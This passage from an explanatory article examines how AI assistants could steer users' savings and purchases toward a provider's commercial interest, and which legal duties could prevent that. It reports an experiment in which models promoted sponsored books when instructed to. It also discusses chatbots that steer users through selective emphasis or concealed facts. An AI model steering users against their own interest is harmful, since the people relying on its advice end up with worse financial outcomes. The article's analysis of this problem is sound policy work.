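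That case closely resembles Paul's, except that clients mostly kept an allocation instead of adjusting an estimate. It also shows how such cases can be proved. The SEC could compare what the firm had told clients with how it had really chosen the number, without working out how much cash each client should have held.

The FTC also challenged a preset number when it sued the cash-advance app Dave in November 2024. It alleged that the app had charged many customers a 15% "tip" by default, which they either didn't know about or didn't know how to avoid. In the UK, the CMA has acted against mattress companies over countdown timers, hotel platforms over scarcity claims and an online shop over urgency claims, according to Ashurst. In November 2025, the CMA also opened investigations into Wayfair and Appliances Direct over countdowns and time-limited offers.

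None of these cases concerned an anchor in a chatbot's reply, which may be harder to investigate. Every visitor to a shop can see its countdown, and Schwab's cash allocations were on record. A chatbot's suggestions may differ between users and change overnight, so an investigator would need the provider's logs and its instructions to the chatbot.

### What developers promise

Developers' own rules can go further than the law. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, prohibited an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counted psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering. This would rule out an assistant's attempt to raise users' savings for its own ends, but it applies less clearly to an unintentional anchor, since a model that repeats a common figure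 such as 14% has no agenda.

When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that product results were unsponsored and ranked by relevance. However, it said that when choosing between merchants selling the same product, ChatGPT would consider, among other factors, whether they offered its checkout. Merchants pay OpenAI a fee on purchases made through that checkout, so OpenAI has a financial interest in the choice. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence the answers.

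Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertising and that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses. It promised to explain its reasons if it reconsidered.

These commitments are not evidence that the companies keep them. An outside auditor could check OpenAI's promise about advertising by asking ChatGPT the same questions with and without ads and comparing the recommendations. The auditor would need access to the ranking system to test whether checkout fees affect ChatGPT's choice of merchant. A company's promise about its own chatbot also may not cover products that other businesses build on its models. In the e-book experiment, models from several leading companies promoted sponsored books when the researchers instructed them to.

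### A duty of loyalty

Zac and Gal think lawmakers should seriously consider giving AI intermediaries duties like those of a fiduciary, requiring them to serve users rather than advertisers or platforms. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's data, and he calls these companies "information fiduciaries".

Such a duty would close several of the gaps above. It could cover advice on a savings rate as well as a fund, and a general-purpose assistant as well as a bank's. It could also cover an assistant that promotes the worse product using only true statements. It would help with the problem of small losses too, because courts can often make disloyal fiduciaries hand over their profits without proof of what each client lost. A court could make the provider give up the 550 million even if nobody could say how much Ines would otherwise have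 saved.

One objection is that checking whether advice suits each user and keeping records of it is expensive, so companies might have free assistants refuse to discuss pensions. That would mostly hurt people who can't afford a human adviser. The concern is real, since the chatbot in the fund experiment prevented many mistakes when it promoted the better fund. Some evidence suggests that stricter duties can still help on balance. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied an American proposal to impose a fiduciary duty on brokers selling retirement products. After the proposal was announced, sales of high-fee variable annuities, a kind of retirement investment, fell by about half, and they estimated that investors were better off overall. However, they studied human brokers who already earned money from each sale, so the costs for a free chatbot could be quite different.

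Another objection is that "loyalty" is vague. A duty of loyalty clearly forbids an assistant to recommend a worse fund for a commission. It is less clear whether a company may list its own product first when the alternatives are equally good, or whether an assistant must argue with a user who has already decided to save 6%. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper problem with Balkin's idea in 2019, arguing that a company whose profits depend on advertising can't easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. If they are right, a general duty of loyalty might be either too weak to change much or strong enough to prohibit advertising-based business models, and lawmakers should say which they intend.

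It is also hard to prove what a user's interest was. Paul's best savings rate depends on how he values spending now against spending later, which no court can observe. Greubel and colleagues avoid this difficulty by proposing a rule that covers only dominated products. Under the rule, a firm should not recommend such a product unless it documents something about the client that makes the product the better choice. They also suggest that firms record their recommendations and the alternatives they considered. A regulator could enforce these requirements with little more than arithmetic, but they would not cover savings rates, because neither 10% nor 14% dominates the other.

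A wider rule could require the provider to give the same advice it would give without a financial interest. A regulator would compare the assistant's suggestions with and without the provider's commercial instructions, and wouldn't need to know what was best for Paul. If the assistant suggests 10% without those instructions and 14% with them, the provider has broken the rule. An assistant that suggests 14% both times would pass, even if it had copied the figure from old web pages.
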